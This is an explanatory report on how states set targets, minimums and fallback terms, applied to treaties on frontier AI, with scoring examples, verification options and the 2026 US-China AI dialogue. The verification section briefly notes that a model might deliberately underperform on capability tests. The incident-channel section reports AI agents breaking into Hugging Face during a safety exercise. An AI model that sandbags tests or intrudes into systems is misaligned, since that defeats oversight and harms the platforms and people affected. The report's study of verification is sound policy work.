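# Negotiating positions and fallback terms in international AI agreements

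## What are targets, minimums and fallback terms in a treaty negotiation?

In international negotiation, a state's position is what it asks for, what it would settle for and what it would refuse. Governments usually work this out before talks open and put it into a mandate, the instructions that authorise and limit their negotiators. Fallback terms are a weaker package, prepared in advance, that a state would sign if it could not get the one it wanted. These ideas come from bargaining theory and from long diplomatic practice on trade, weapons and the environment, and they are now relevant to agreements about the most capable AI systems.

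The *Multilateral Environmental Agreements Negotiator's Handbook* (Kulovesi, Recio and colleagues, 2024) recommends that a delegation's mandate set out objectives, bottom lines and red lines, with "options and fallbacks" so that delegates can respond as a text changes during a meeting. It also advises governments to base the mandate on national interests rather than particular wording. That seems right, because a delegation ordered to secure one exact sentence can't accept a different sentence that would do the same job.

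### The basic terms

A *target* is the outcome a negotiator aims for. A *minimum* is the worst deal the negotiator would still prefer to no deal. The bargaining literature calls this the reservation point, which is unrelated to a treaty reservation, a statement by which a state joins a treaty but excludes or changes a provision for itself. A state's *no-agreement alternative* is what it gets if the talks fail, better known as its BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement").

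The acronym BATNA comes from Roger Fisher, William Ury and Bruce Patton's book *Getting to Yes*, though game theorists had already used the idea under names such as "threat point" and "disagreement point". Sebenius (2016), in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, reduces it to asking of any proposed deal, "as compared to what?" His rule is that a party should accept no deal worth less to it, on average across the possible outcomes, than what would follow from refusing. A government's minimum therefore depends on its forecast of what would happen without a deal, not on how tough it feels, and should change when that forecast changes.

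Numbers make this easier to see. Suppose two states, A and B, can divide a gain of 100 if they reach a deal. A's no-agreement alternative is worth 30 to it, so A's minimum is 30. B's minimum, worked out the same way, is 20. Call A's share $x$. A will sign only if $x$ is at least 30. B gets $100-x$ and will sign only if that is at least 20, so $x$ can't be more than 80. A's share can therefore lie anywhere from 30 to 80:

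$$30 \le x \le 80$$

That interval is the *bargaining range*, the set of deals that each party likes at least as much as no deal. Its width is 100 − 30 − 20 = 50, which is also the total the two states lose if they fail to agree.

A bargaining range doesn't always exist. If A's minimum were 60 and B's were 50, they would need 110 in total, but there would be only 100 to divide. Rowe, in *More Terms in Negotiation*, an MIT course sheet, calls this a negative bargaining range and notes that there will be no settlement unless one or both parties change their reservation points. The glossary of Air University, a US Air Force institution, uses "bargaining range" slightly differently. It gives each party its own range and calls the overlap the "zone of possible agreement", which is the 30-to-80 interval above.

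Suppose A's target is 70 and B's is 60. The targets add up to 130, which is more than there is to divide, so at least one state will be disappointed, even though every split inside the range is better for both than no agreement. *The Process of Negotiation*, a United Nations guide for conference delegates, lists common causes of failed talks, including the rejection of a beneficial deal because it is less than a delegation had hoped for. A delegation that does this treats its target as its minimum. If A rejects an offer of 50 because it wanted 70, it is left with no agreement, which is worth only 30 to it.

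Fallback terms fall between the target and the minimum. A might draft one treaty that it values at 70 and a thinner one that it values at 45, and tell its delegates to try for the thinner one if they can't get the first. Its minimum is still 30. The minimum is a threshold of value that many different texts could meet, whereas fallback terms are a specific written package. A government can set its fallback terms at its minimum, but it has no reason to set them lower. A position that names more than one acceptable outcome in order of preference ("the 70 package, or failing that the 45 package") is a *tiered position*. A state can keep its tiers private in its delegates' mandate or show them to the other side.

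Among other simplifications, the example assumes that A and B both know everything in it, while real negotiators mostly have to guess. The Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, in *reservation point*, advises negotiators to assess their own alternative, target and reservation point, then estimate the same three things for their counterpart. If A wrongly believes that B's minimum is 50, A will think that 50 is the most it can get for itself, and may never ask for the other 30 it could have gotten.

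The total isn't fixed at 100 either, because treaties contain many provisions and states value them differently. The UN guide gives three ways to close a gap: divide the difference, give the other side something else it values, or find a solution that lets everyone meet their aims. Dividing the difference moves a deal along the range, while the other two methods can widen the range or create one where none existed.

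### Three things called a fallback

The word "fallback" causes trouble, because people use it for at least three different things.

One meaning of "fallback" is the weaker package that a state would still sign. Kulovesi and colleagues use the word this way, and "fallback terms" has this meaning in the rest of this report.

"Fallback" can also mean what happens if there is no deal. Sebenius quotes a Harvard Business School colleague, Francesca Gino, describing a BATNA as a "fallback alternative" for when the parties fail to agree. A minister who asks "what's our fallback?" could reasonably get either a draft of a more limited treaty or a briefing on what happens without one. A better no-agreement alternative generally strengthens a state's bargaining position, but it is much less clear whether it helps to have a more limited treaty ready and to let others know about it.

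The remaining sense of "fallback term" is a clause in a treaty that takes effect when another part of the treaty fails. For example, an AI agreement might create an international inspection body and provide that, if the body isn't working within two years, the parties will send each other annual reports instead. Every party accepts this clause by joining the treaty, so nobody has to concede anything further when it takes effect.

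Sebenius thinks people also get the no-deal sense wrong in other ways, several of which matter for states. A party's best alternative to one agreement may be a different agreement. For example, a government that can't get a global treaty might still get one with its allies. Every party has an alternative, even if it's a dreadful one, because some course of action always follows a refusal. Alternatives also shift during the talks, which is a reason to keep reassessing them rather than wait for a breakdown.

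Sebenius's most useful correction is to the habit of describing a BATNA as the best a party can do without the other side. Often the parties must keep dealing with each other even if talks fail, as a dockworkers' union and the shipping companies must, and what each gets from "no deal" depends on what the other does next. Two rival AI powers seem to be a clear case. If their talks collapse, neither can leave the relationship, and how each fares depends on how fast and how carefully the other builds. Sebenius suggests asking what the full consequences of saying no would be for both sides. Sometimes the answer is that a party should keep negotiating while still saying no, because time is improving its position.

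### What changes with many states

Each state that joins a negotiation adds another minimum that the deal must satisfy. If a state C with a minimum of 40 joins the two-party example and the total gain stays at 100, the three minimums add up to 90, leaving only 10 to bargain over. A fourth state, D, with a minimum of 15 would raise the sum to 105, which is more than the total gain, so no deal could satisfy all four.

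The effect of a state's minimum terms depends on the conference's procedure. The UN guide describes an "area of possible agreement" that excludes any wording even one participant finds unacceptable. Where a conference works by consensus, this gives each state a veto, and the most demanding government on each point sets the limit for everyone. If consensus fails, a delegation may ask for a vote. The guide is written with conference resolutions in mind, though, and a vote helps less with a treaty, because a state that loses the vote on the text can still decline to join.

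In practice, fewer minimums constrain the talks than the number of delegations would suggest. According to the United Nations' *Fundamentals of Negotiation*, many delegations don't hold a particularly strong position on a typical issue, because the proposal barely affects them or they already find it acceptable. The delegations that most want to shape the outcome drive the talks, especially those with opposed aims.

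States also bargain in coalitions. In large conferences, the most important negotiations take place between representatives of groups. This is quicker than having everybody speak, and probably gives small delegations a more skilled advocate than they could provide themselves. But group positions are rigid. According to the UN guide, members of a group can easily insist on what they won't accept, but find it hard to win the others over to a new proposal. The spokesperson therefore arrives with a compromise that leaves little room to negotiate, and must justify any departure from it to the members. A coalition's minimum thus tends to be higher than the minimums of most of its members.

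States can also go ahead without the holdouts. In the four-state example, suppose that leaving C out cuts the total gain from 100 to 80. A, B and D need 65 between them, so a three-way deal is possible where the four-way deal was not. But C's alternative to joining is now a world in which the other three have a treaty, which could be better or worse for C than no treaty at all. C will ask for more before it joins if it can enjoy the benefits from outside, and for less if membership brings something it needs. The members may also need more than 65 once they consider what C will do while they are bound. For an agreement on advanced AI, a holdout with leading AI developers on its territory would presumably matter far more than one with none.

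### Why states might want an agreement on frontier AI

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the systems it covers keep changing. Regulators often approximate it with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, suggests a threshold of roughly $10^{26}$ to $10^{27}$ FLOPs (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of training), together with capabilities well beyond those of earlier systems.

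According to the same piece, the main reason for wanting an agreement is that governments with very different politics worry about the same few dangers: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or nuclear command systems, help for terrorists who want biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and highly autonomous systems that their operators can't control. These harms can cross borders, so a state that regulated its own developers perfectly could still suffer from a system trained elsewhere.

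A second reason is the fear of one-sided restraint. A government that limits only its own developers carries the burden alone and may hand the lead to a rival. Donald Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails in September 2026 because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An agreement can ease this fear by making each state's restraint conditional on everybody else's, if the parties can verify that the others comply. But a state that expects to win the race without a treaty has an attractive alternative to an agreement, and so a high minimum.

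Rivals in military technology may also have good reason to reject a beneficial deal because the other side seems to gain more, which the UN guide treats as a mistake. If B's larger gain makes B more dangerous to A, A has to subtract that danger from its own gain before comparing the deal with no deal.

### Dialogue and negotiation

Governments can negotiate, with each side giving something up in return for the other's doing so, or they can hold a dialogue, in which they exchange information and each then does what it thinks best. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, make roughly this distinction and argue that US-China talks on AI should remain a dialogue. Each government would describe how it tests models and reduces particular risks, and neither would adopt a safety measure only because the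 other had agreed to. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes official texts in which both governments use the language of dialogue, saying that the forum they set up in September 2026 is for exchanging views on risks and benefits.

A fair test of whether a commitment is something to trade is whether the state would make it anyway. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, neither leader's policy depended on the other's, and the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. By contrast, Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander cite, wants agreements that would probably put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on US capabilities. Governments would have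 to trade constraints like those, so a government that pursues them needs a target and a minimum.

MacCarthy and Schonander say, however, that red lines and limits on releasing models might eventually enter the dialogue, once the parties trust each other more. Even before then, a government that explains which risks it takes most seriously gives some hints about what it would concede to reduce them.

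Deciding how much to reveal about one's minimum is hard. If B learns that A would take 30, B has little reason to offer 50. But if A hides its minimum so well that B thinks it is 90, B may conclude that no deal is possible and stop trying. The United Nations' *Competitive Bargaining vs. Cooperative problem solving* leans towards openness where the parties treat the negotiation as a joint problem, and suggests that perhaps the other side should even know one's "bottom line".

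A state that wants an agreement on frontier AI therefore has to decide how to set its target, its minimum and any fallback terms in between, and whether to reveal them or even commit to them in public. Negotiators also have to find treaty terms that states with different minimums will all sign.

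## How does a government decide the least it can accept?

A government can work out its minimum in five steps. It forecasts what would happen without a deal, lists the issues a treaty would cover, decides how much each issue matters, scores possible packages of terms, and sets the lowest score it would accept. A delegation that skips the middle steps and sets a separate minimum for each clause can't tell whether to accept weaker inspections in exchange for a stricter limit on training. In a treaty with many provisions, it will constantly need to make such trades.

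### Scoring a package of terms

Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Harvard, set out the standard way of doing this in his 1982 book *The Art and Science of Negotiation*. The government gives each possible outcome on an issue a score between 0, for the worst outcome under discussion, and 1, for the best. It gives each issue a weight, with the weights adding up to 100. It then multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results:

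$$S = w_1s_1 + w_2s_2 + \dots + w_ns_n$$

Corvia, an invented state, has a few advanced AI developers of its own and worries about those elsewhere. It cares about five issues: the compute threshold (weight 30), inspections (25), incident reporting (20), chip controls (15) and the notice a party must give before leaving (10).

An issue's weight should measure how much Corvia gains when that issue moves from its worst outcome to its best, which is easy to confuse with how important the subject sounds. If every serious draft has a notice period of between a few months and a year, exit rules should get a small weight, even though Corvia's lawyers may think they are vital, because the difference between drafts is small.

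The table shows three packages. Each cell gives the outcome, followed by the points it earns.

| Issue | Weight | Target package | Fallback package | Weak offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 30 | $10^{25}$ FLOPs: 30 | $10^{26}$ FLOPs: 18 | $10^{27}$ FLOPs: 6 |
| Inspections | 25 | At short notice: 25 | Scheduled visits: 15 | Exchange of documents: 5 |
| Incident reporting | 20 | Within 3 days: 20 | Within 30 days: 10 | Within 3 days: 20 |
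| Chip controls | 15 | Register of chip sales: 6 | Register of chip sales: 6 | None: 0 |
| Exit notice | 10 | 6 months: 5 | 6 months: 5 | 12 months: 10 |
| Total | 100 | 86 | 54 | 41 |

Corvia's target scores 86 rather than 100 because its government would like joint tracking of every advanced chip but doesn't expect to get it. Delegates can also use the scores to see what they can trade. Moving from scheduled visits to short-notice inspections is worth 10 points, so Corvia could give up the register of chip sales, worth 6, and still gain 4 points.

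To find its minimum, Corvia has to put "no deal" on the same scale. Suppose its officials see three possible futures if the talks fail. In the best of them, Corvia signs a smaller agreement with its allies and rival states slow down a little anyway. Ministers think this would be about as good as a treaty scoring 70, and give it a 30% chance. There is a 50% chance that the allies sign but the rivals race on, which is worth 40, and a 20% chance that nobody agrees to anything, which is worth 20. The average is

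$$0.3 \times 70 + 0.5 \times 40 + 0.2 \times 20 = 45$$

Corvia's minimum is 45. It can sign the fallback package, which scores 54, and should refuse the weak offer, which scores 41, even though the weak offer has the fastest incident reporting and the longest exit notice of any proposal. The score for no deal can also be negative, because zero on this scale is the worst treaty under discussion, not the worst possible outcome.

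I think Corvia should be wary of treating 45 as a precise figure. If officials raise the chance of an all-out race from 20% to 40%, and lower the chance of the middle future to match, the average drops to 41 and the weak offer becomes just acceptable. A government that especially dreads the worst future might accept less than the average to avoid risking it.

The method also assumes that the value of one term doesn't depend on the others, which is often false in AI agreements. A strict compute threshold is worth much less to Corvia if nobody can inspect the data centres where a breach would happen. Corvia can score the threshold and the inspections as one issue, or rule out certain combinations before it adds up the scores.

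Governments keep a finished scoresheet private because it would be very useful to the other side, but they may still share parts of it. *Negotiation Analysis*, a textbook on collaborative bargaining, describes talks in which the parties are truthful about their interests but hide their bottom lines. Corvia could say that it cares more about inspections than about exit notice without disclosing the 45.

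### Who sets the mandate

So far Corvia has acted as if it had a single set of preferences, but real mandates come out of bargaining at home. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain both with foreign governments and with their own legislatures, parties, ministries and interest groups. A deal has to be acceptable at both levels. Putnam calls the set of deals that could win approval at home the "win-set", and the limit it places on negotiators is the ratification constraint.

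A legislature may insist on a particular term, whatever the treaty's overall score. Suppose Corvia's parliament will reject any treaty without a register of chip sales. If the negotiators start from the fallback package and trade the register for short-notice inspections, the score rises from 54 to 58, but parliament will vote the treaty down. Corvia's mandate therefore needs both a minimum score and a list of required terms.

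Domestic divisions can also make a deal easier to reach. In Putnam's opening example, the Bonn economic summit of 1978, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. In his account, each government contained people who already wanted the policy that foreigners were asking for, and the summit helped them win the argument at home. *The Ratification Premium*, an article on domestic politics and international agreements, points out that even democratic leaders can get around domestic constraints, for example by striking bargains with other political elites.

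*International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections* (Melnick and Smith, 2022) argues that elections matter more than ratification because many agreements never face a formal vote. In the paper's model, a leader gains a fixed benefit from having a deal and loses the square of the concession made. The benefit is 1/2 for a dovish leader and 1/4 for a hawkish one. Both would sign a deal with a concession of 1/3, which loses them 1/9, but only the dove would accept a concession of 2/3, which loses 4/9. The least a country can accept therefore changes when a hawk replaces a dove, and a hawk who inherits the 2/3 deal can credibly threaten to leave it. The paper's real example is the Iran nuclear deal, which Barack Obama's government concluded in 2015 and Donald Trump abandoned in 2018.

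Voters can also affect what a government will accept. In Melnick and Smith's model, if voters choose between candidates by asking who would renegotiate better, a hawk may turn down a mutually beneficial deal before the election or, in extreme cases, accept a worse one than a dove would. Melnick and Smith also find that the Schelling conjecture, the idea that constraints at home strengthen a negotiator abroad, holds only under some conditions.

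The European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom write their mandates differently, and trade talks offer the clearest examples. In the EU, Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets the procedure. The Commission usually recommends opening talks, and the Council, which represents the member states, authorises them and names the negotiator. The Council may also issue negotiating directives and appoint a committee that the negotiator must consult. Many agreements then need the European Parliament's consent. The Council often keeps its directives confidential, although it published those for the transatlantic trade talks in 2014.

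The US Congress has written negotiating objectives into trade law. The 2015 trade priorities act listed objectives by subject and required the administration to publish a detailed summary of its aims at least 30 days before starting talks with a country. In return, Congress offered to vote on qualifying agreements without amending them. That arrangement covered trade rather than security, and it lapsed in 2021. A formal treaty on frontier AI would need the support of two-thirds of the senators present, and the president would have to guess what terms they would accept, with no statutory list of objectives to start from.

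The British government has published its objectives before major trade talks. The document for the talks it opened with the United States in 2020 listed what Britain wanted and said that the National Health Service would not be part of the negotiations. Parliament doesn't have to approve such objectives beforehand. Its formal role begins once the government has signed a treaty and wants to ratify it.

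Other states can learn a good deal about a government's target from these published documents, and sometimes what it will refuse. The documents generally omit how much the government values one objective against another, which weaker package it would take, and what it expects to happen if the talks fail. A published mandate therefore lacks most of the information needed to estimate a government's minimum.

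### What moves a minimum in AI

The more dangerous a government thinks unrestricted AI development is, the worse it expects to do without a deal, and so the lower the minimum it will accept. It may also change how much weight it gives to its different goals. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points to nuclear treaties, where states that feared a catastrophe accepted international inspections they might otherwise have found intolerably intrusive.

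Expecting large benefits from AI generally raises a government's minimum. If Corvia's ministers think advanced AI will greatly increase economic growth, they'll want more in exchange for signing a treaty that delays it. A treaty that shares the benefits of AI could make up for some of the delayed growth. Two governments with the same view of the danger can therefore have very different minimums if they expect different benefits.

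A government's minimum also depends on its lead over rivals. Finke assumes that American models are about 7 months ahead of Chinese ones, using a 2026 estimate by Emberson. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, acknowledge that cooperation might be unnecessary in the short term if the United States kept its lead through chip export controls and very strong protection for its models. The US government could then regulate frontier development by itself. If American officials believe this, they will set a high minimum.

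How long a state could pause before losing its lead depends on how its rival makes progress, as well as on the size of the lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and gets about 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. When the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up rather than six, because it has fewer new ideas to pick up. If it had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. A government with a six-month lead could therefore be fairly relaxed about a pause or very anxious.

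Ordinary treaty practice handles speed worse than any other factor, because a government's minimum can go out of date while delegates are still talking. In Gan's model, available compute doubles every six months, so it grows eightfold during 18 months of negotiations. By the end of the talks, several companies might be able to afford a training run that only one could afford at the start. A threshold that looked strict in the first draft might then matter much less, or cover many more developers than anyone intended.

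A deal can also stop being acceptable after states have signed it. Gan considers two rivals that pause frontier development while their stock of chips keeps growing. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a rival that secretly restarts can reach the old frontier, and the less time the other has to respond. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months after two years. In the main example, cooperation is worth the cost of monitoring only if the response time is at least 6.89 months, and it falls below that at month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation viable until month 31.8, while doubling it rules cooperation out from the start.

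These dates depend on assumed inputs, several of them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they aren't predictions. The mechanism still seems plausible, so a government should set a review date for the minimum in its mandate and ask whether a package will still be acceptable in two years.

### Verification as part of the minimum

Corvia's scores assume that everybody keeps the deal. A government also has to allow for *verification*, the means by which one party checks that another is complying. Let $V$ be the value of a deal that the other side keeps, $L$ the loss if it cheats undetected, $p$ the probability of that happening, and $N$ the value of no deal. The government should accept when

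$$(1-p)V - pL \ge N$$

which means that the probability of undetected cheating can be no higher than

$$p \le \frac{V-N}{V+L}$$

With $V=60$, $L=80$ and $N=10$, the limit is 50/140, or about 0.36. If the government judges the risk to be more serious and lowers $N$ to −20, the limit rises to 80/140, or about 0.57, so it can rationally accept weaker verification.

However, a government that thinks AI is more dangerous will probably also think that secret cheating would do more damage. If $L$ rises from 80 to 164 when $N$ falls to −20, the limit goes back to about 0.36. So whether fear makes a government less demanding about verification depends on whether it fears an open race more than a hidden one. The formula also leaves out cheating that Corvia detects too late to act on, which should be included in $p$ along with cheating it never finds.

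With $L$ still at 80 and no deal at 45, the formula makes Corvia's target package, worth 86, acceptable with up to a 25% chance of undetected cheating. The fallback package, worth 54, is acceptable only up to about 7%. It also replaces short-notice inspections with scheduled visits, which probably makes cheating harder to catch. If the chance of undetected cheating is 10%, Corvia needs a package worth about 59 rather than 45, so the fallback isn't good enough. Restoring short-notice inspections would raise its score to 64 and make it acceptable, even if the inspections did nothing to deter cheating.

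Two reviews give the most detailed answers to how small $p$ could be in practice. One is by Scher and Thiergart (dated November 2024, but published online in 2025). The other is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation RAND. The preparation times below are Scher and Thiergart's estimates, and the weaknesses come from both reviews.

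| What a state wants to check | Method | Preparation time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared chips are where they should be | A register, with inspectors counting chips | Under 1 year | Misses undeclared chips |
| Chips haven't moved, without regular visits | Chips answer timed signals that show their location | 2–4 years | An attacker could steal a chip's secret key and fake the answer |
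| Known chips aren't part of a large training run | Limits on data flowing between small groups of chips | Under 1 year | Better methods of training across many sites |
| A training run happened as declared | Rerunning parts of it | 1–5 years | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| The model in use is the one that passed the tests | Secure hardware compares the two | 1–4 years | Current chips may not withstand attack by a powerful state |
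| Developers follow agreed safety practices | Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Under 1 year | A small, loyal team might keep a secret |

A government that needed an agreement soon would thus have to rely mainly on people and physical access. Scher and Thiergart stress that access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors who are allowed to read the code on a cluster of chips don't need a device to infer what the chips are doing. But they also see some of the developer's most valuable secrets. Corvia's score for inspections should therefore combine what it gains from visiting other states' data centres with what it loses by opening its own.

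More recent work hasn't removed the trade-off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. It also cites an assessment that the most demanding level of AI auditing, designed to catch active deception, isn't yet feasible.

Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about what states could eventually build. They describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. The last three could offer some assurance with little preparation. The three technical layers will probably be possible to circumvent until researchers improve them substantially.

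An example with invented numbers shows why several layers would help. If each of the three human layers had an independent 30% chance of catching a violation, a cheat would escape all of them about 34% of the time. That is just inside the 0.36 limit in the first example, even if the other side was certain to cheat. Six such layers would reduce this to about 12%. But the human layers may well fail together, since a government that picks a few loyal engineers and watches them closely makes whistleblowing, interviews and spying all less likely to work. This is difficult at present because AI projects are large. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, but they warn that automation could reduce the number of people a secret project needs.

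Both reviews identify a serious gap in rules about what a model can do. Scher and Thiergart note that tests may fail to bring out a model's full abilities, and that a developer, or even the model itself, might deliberately underperform. Baker and colleagues add that a rule such as "score below this level on that test" may be easy to check but still not prevent the harm that worried governments. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly observes that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts can validate, while AI has no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome in advance. Limits on chips and computation are easier to verify than limits on capability, although capability is closer to what governments care about.

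The other large gap is hidden compute. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: confirming that declared activities happened, confirming that they followed the rules, ruling out undeclared use of known data centres, and ruling out secret data centres. A cheat needs to defeat only the weakest of these checks. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that the search for secret facilities will fail first as dangerous training comes to require less compute. They cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which located the facilities housing only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI deliberately looked only for large sites, and it identified the owners of far more chips than it located, but hundreds of thousands or even millions still have no known owner.

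For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would rather follow chips from the factory than search for secret buildings. Very few companies can make advanced chips, so new ones are easier to track than those already in circulation. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller centres.

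Corvia's score for its most heavily weighted issue, the compute threshold for training runs, should reflect how easy violations are to detect. Assuming an H100 performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second and a training run uses 40% of that capacity, a three-month run of $10^{26}$ FLOPs takes around 32,000 chips. Satellites should be able to find that many chips in one place, but they might miss the 3,200 or so needed for a run of $10^{25}$ FLOPs. A cheat could also stretch the larger run over a year, using about 8,000 chips, or divide it among several sites. Corvia gave the $10^{25}$ threshold the highest score because it covers more of the systems that worry it. But unless inspectors can account for the existing chips, the stricter limit may be worth less to Corvia than the looser one.

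## What have states asked for on AI, and what have they accepted?

Outsiders have to infer a government's position from its speeches, summit texts and the agreements it joins. Speeches are a decent guide to targets but a worse guide to minimums, because a government can rule something out and accept it within months. The deals a government accepts are better evidence of its minimum. If it freely agrees to a deal, its minimum was no higher than that deal, although it may have been much lower.

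The table covers five governments or blocs and the group of states that want a treaty on autonomous weapons. "None reported" means that no lowest acceptable deal appears in press accounts of the talks or in the official texts they quote. A government might have published one elsewhere, such as in an answer to parliament, and most presumably have a private one.

| Actor | Stated target | Stated refusals | Stated minimum | What it accepted |
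|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Keep its lead in AI; exchange testing methods with China | "Globalist regulation"; rules that destroy "trillions of dollars of value" | None reported | A dialogue and incident channel with China; an unwritten understanding on military decisions; weapons talks until 2028 |
| China | AI under human control; wider access for developing countries | Exclusive blocs and technology barriers that hold back other countries | None reported | The same dialogue and channel; by the American account, the same understanding; weapons talks until 2028 |
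| European Union | Binding government oversight of frontier AI | Leaving companies to regulate themselves | None reported | A Council of Europe treaty that lets each party choose how to cover companies |
| United Kingdom | Shared testing of frontier models and a common view of their risks | The Paris summit statement of 2025 | None reported | The Bletchley Declaration of 2023; the Council of Europe treaty |
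| Singapore | A UN framework convention; common technical standards | None reported, though it has given up on a halt | None reported | A declaration calling for binding oversight of frontier AI |
| States seeking an autonomous weapons treaty | Negotiate a binding protocol in 2027 | More discussion in place of negotiation (Austria) | None reported from governments | Two more years of work on a possible accord |

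### The United States and China

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. After the first meeting, in Beijing, China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The ministry described the aims broadly, as promoting AI's development, improving its governance and serving the "common welfare" of the international community.

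US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would build AI rules on its own best practices and values and then "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He doubted that the United States and China would be discussing AI at all if China were ahead.

Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators claimed the opposite, that Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. Each side was claiming that the other needed the talks more, implying that its own alternative to an agreement was better. Both claims are weak evidence, since each side would have had reason to make its claim whether or not it was true.

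The second meeting, in Washington in late September, produced an official dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments published separate accounts. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), as quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), calls the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says its purpose is to exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI. It says the next exchange will take place "by November 2026". The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", refers to the risks and benefits of AI, and places the next exchange "in November 2026". Otherwise the two passages are nearly identical.

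The White House also said that both countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said that it attached importance to the American position and "respects the US side's wording". This polite reply did not commit China to anything, and China's own text kept "AI".

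Using two names does no harm in a forum that only exchanges views, and it spared each government a pointless concession. But it could cause trouble if the two countries ever agreed to limit "SI". Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so one country could argue that the limits didn't apply to any system that existed yet.

Something similar had happened with the phrase "strategic stability" at the May summit in Beijing. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts of the summit and concludes that they meant different things by the phrase. Liu calls this ambiguity "mutually useful". It let Washington advertise deals and Beijing advertise a doctrine. By September, both sides were describing their relationship in the same words, "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", though they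 may still have understood them differently.

#### The incident channel

Neither government has said which incidents would call for a message. Berkowitz (2026) noted this gap the day after the summit in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and added that it was unclear what each side would tell the other. Several specialists have since told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, what the channel would need.

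Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, pointed out that a government can't report an incident it hasn't heard about, so each country would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably to assign technical staff to the job. He thought one likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites or other online resources in either country. This had already happened within the West in July 2026, when nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise.

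Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and said that anything touching nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. These differences affect the deal's value. A channel with Triolo's threshold might carry a message every few months and reveal a fair amount about each country's developers, while one with Chan's could go unused for years.

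Chris McGuire, the former official who wants agreements that put real constraints on China, told a panel that the modest September result might already be close to the most the relationship could support, which would mean the bargaining range is narrow. Nobody outside the two governments can check this, because neither has made its minimum terms public. His claim is a little more persuasive because he wants a stronger agreement and has no obvious reason to play down the chances of one.

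#### From New York to Shenzhen

Bessent set out American expectations for the November meeting in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November. In prepared remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, he said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. He also expected the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but warned that the two countries' interests wouldn't always coincide.

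This was a more modest aim than the one he had described in May, because rolling out American practices to the world would require other countries to adopt them. He may have lowered his aim, or he may just have spoken differently in a diplomatic speech than in a television interview.

Chip controls stayed outside the dialogue. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China has long objected to such controls, and in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative it opposed using technological monopolies and unilateral measures to hold back other countries' AI. If the US government had wanted a grand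 bargain, it might have held the new controls back to trade. It apparently preferred the controls to whatever China might have offered for them, or thought China wouldn't have offered much.

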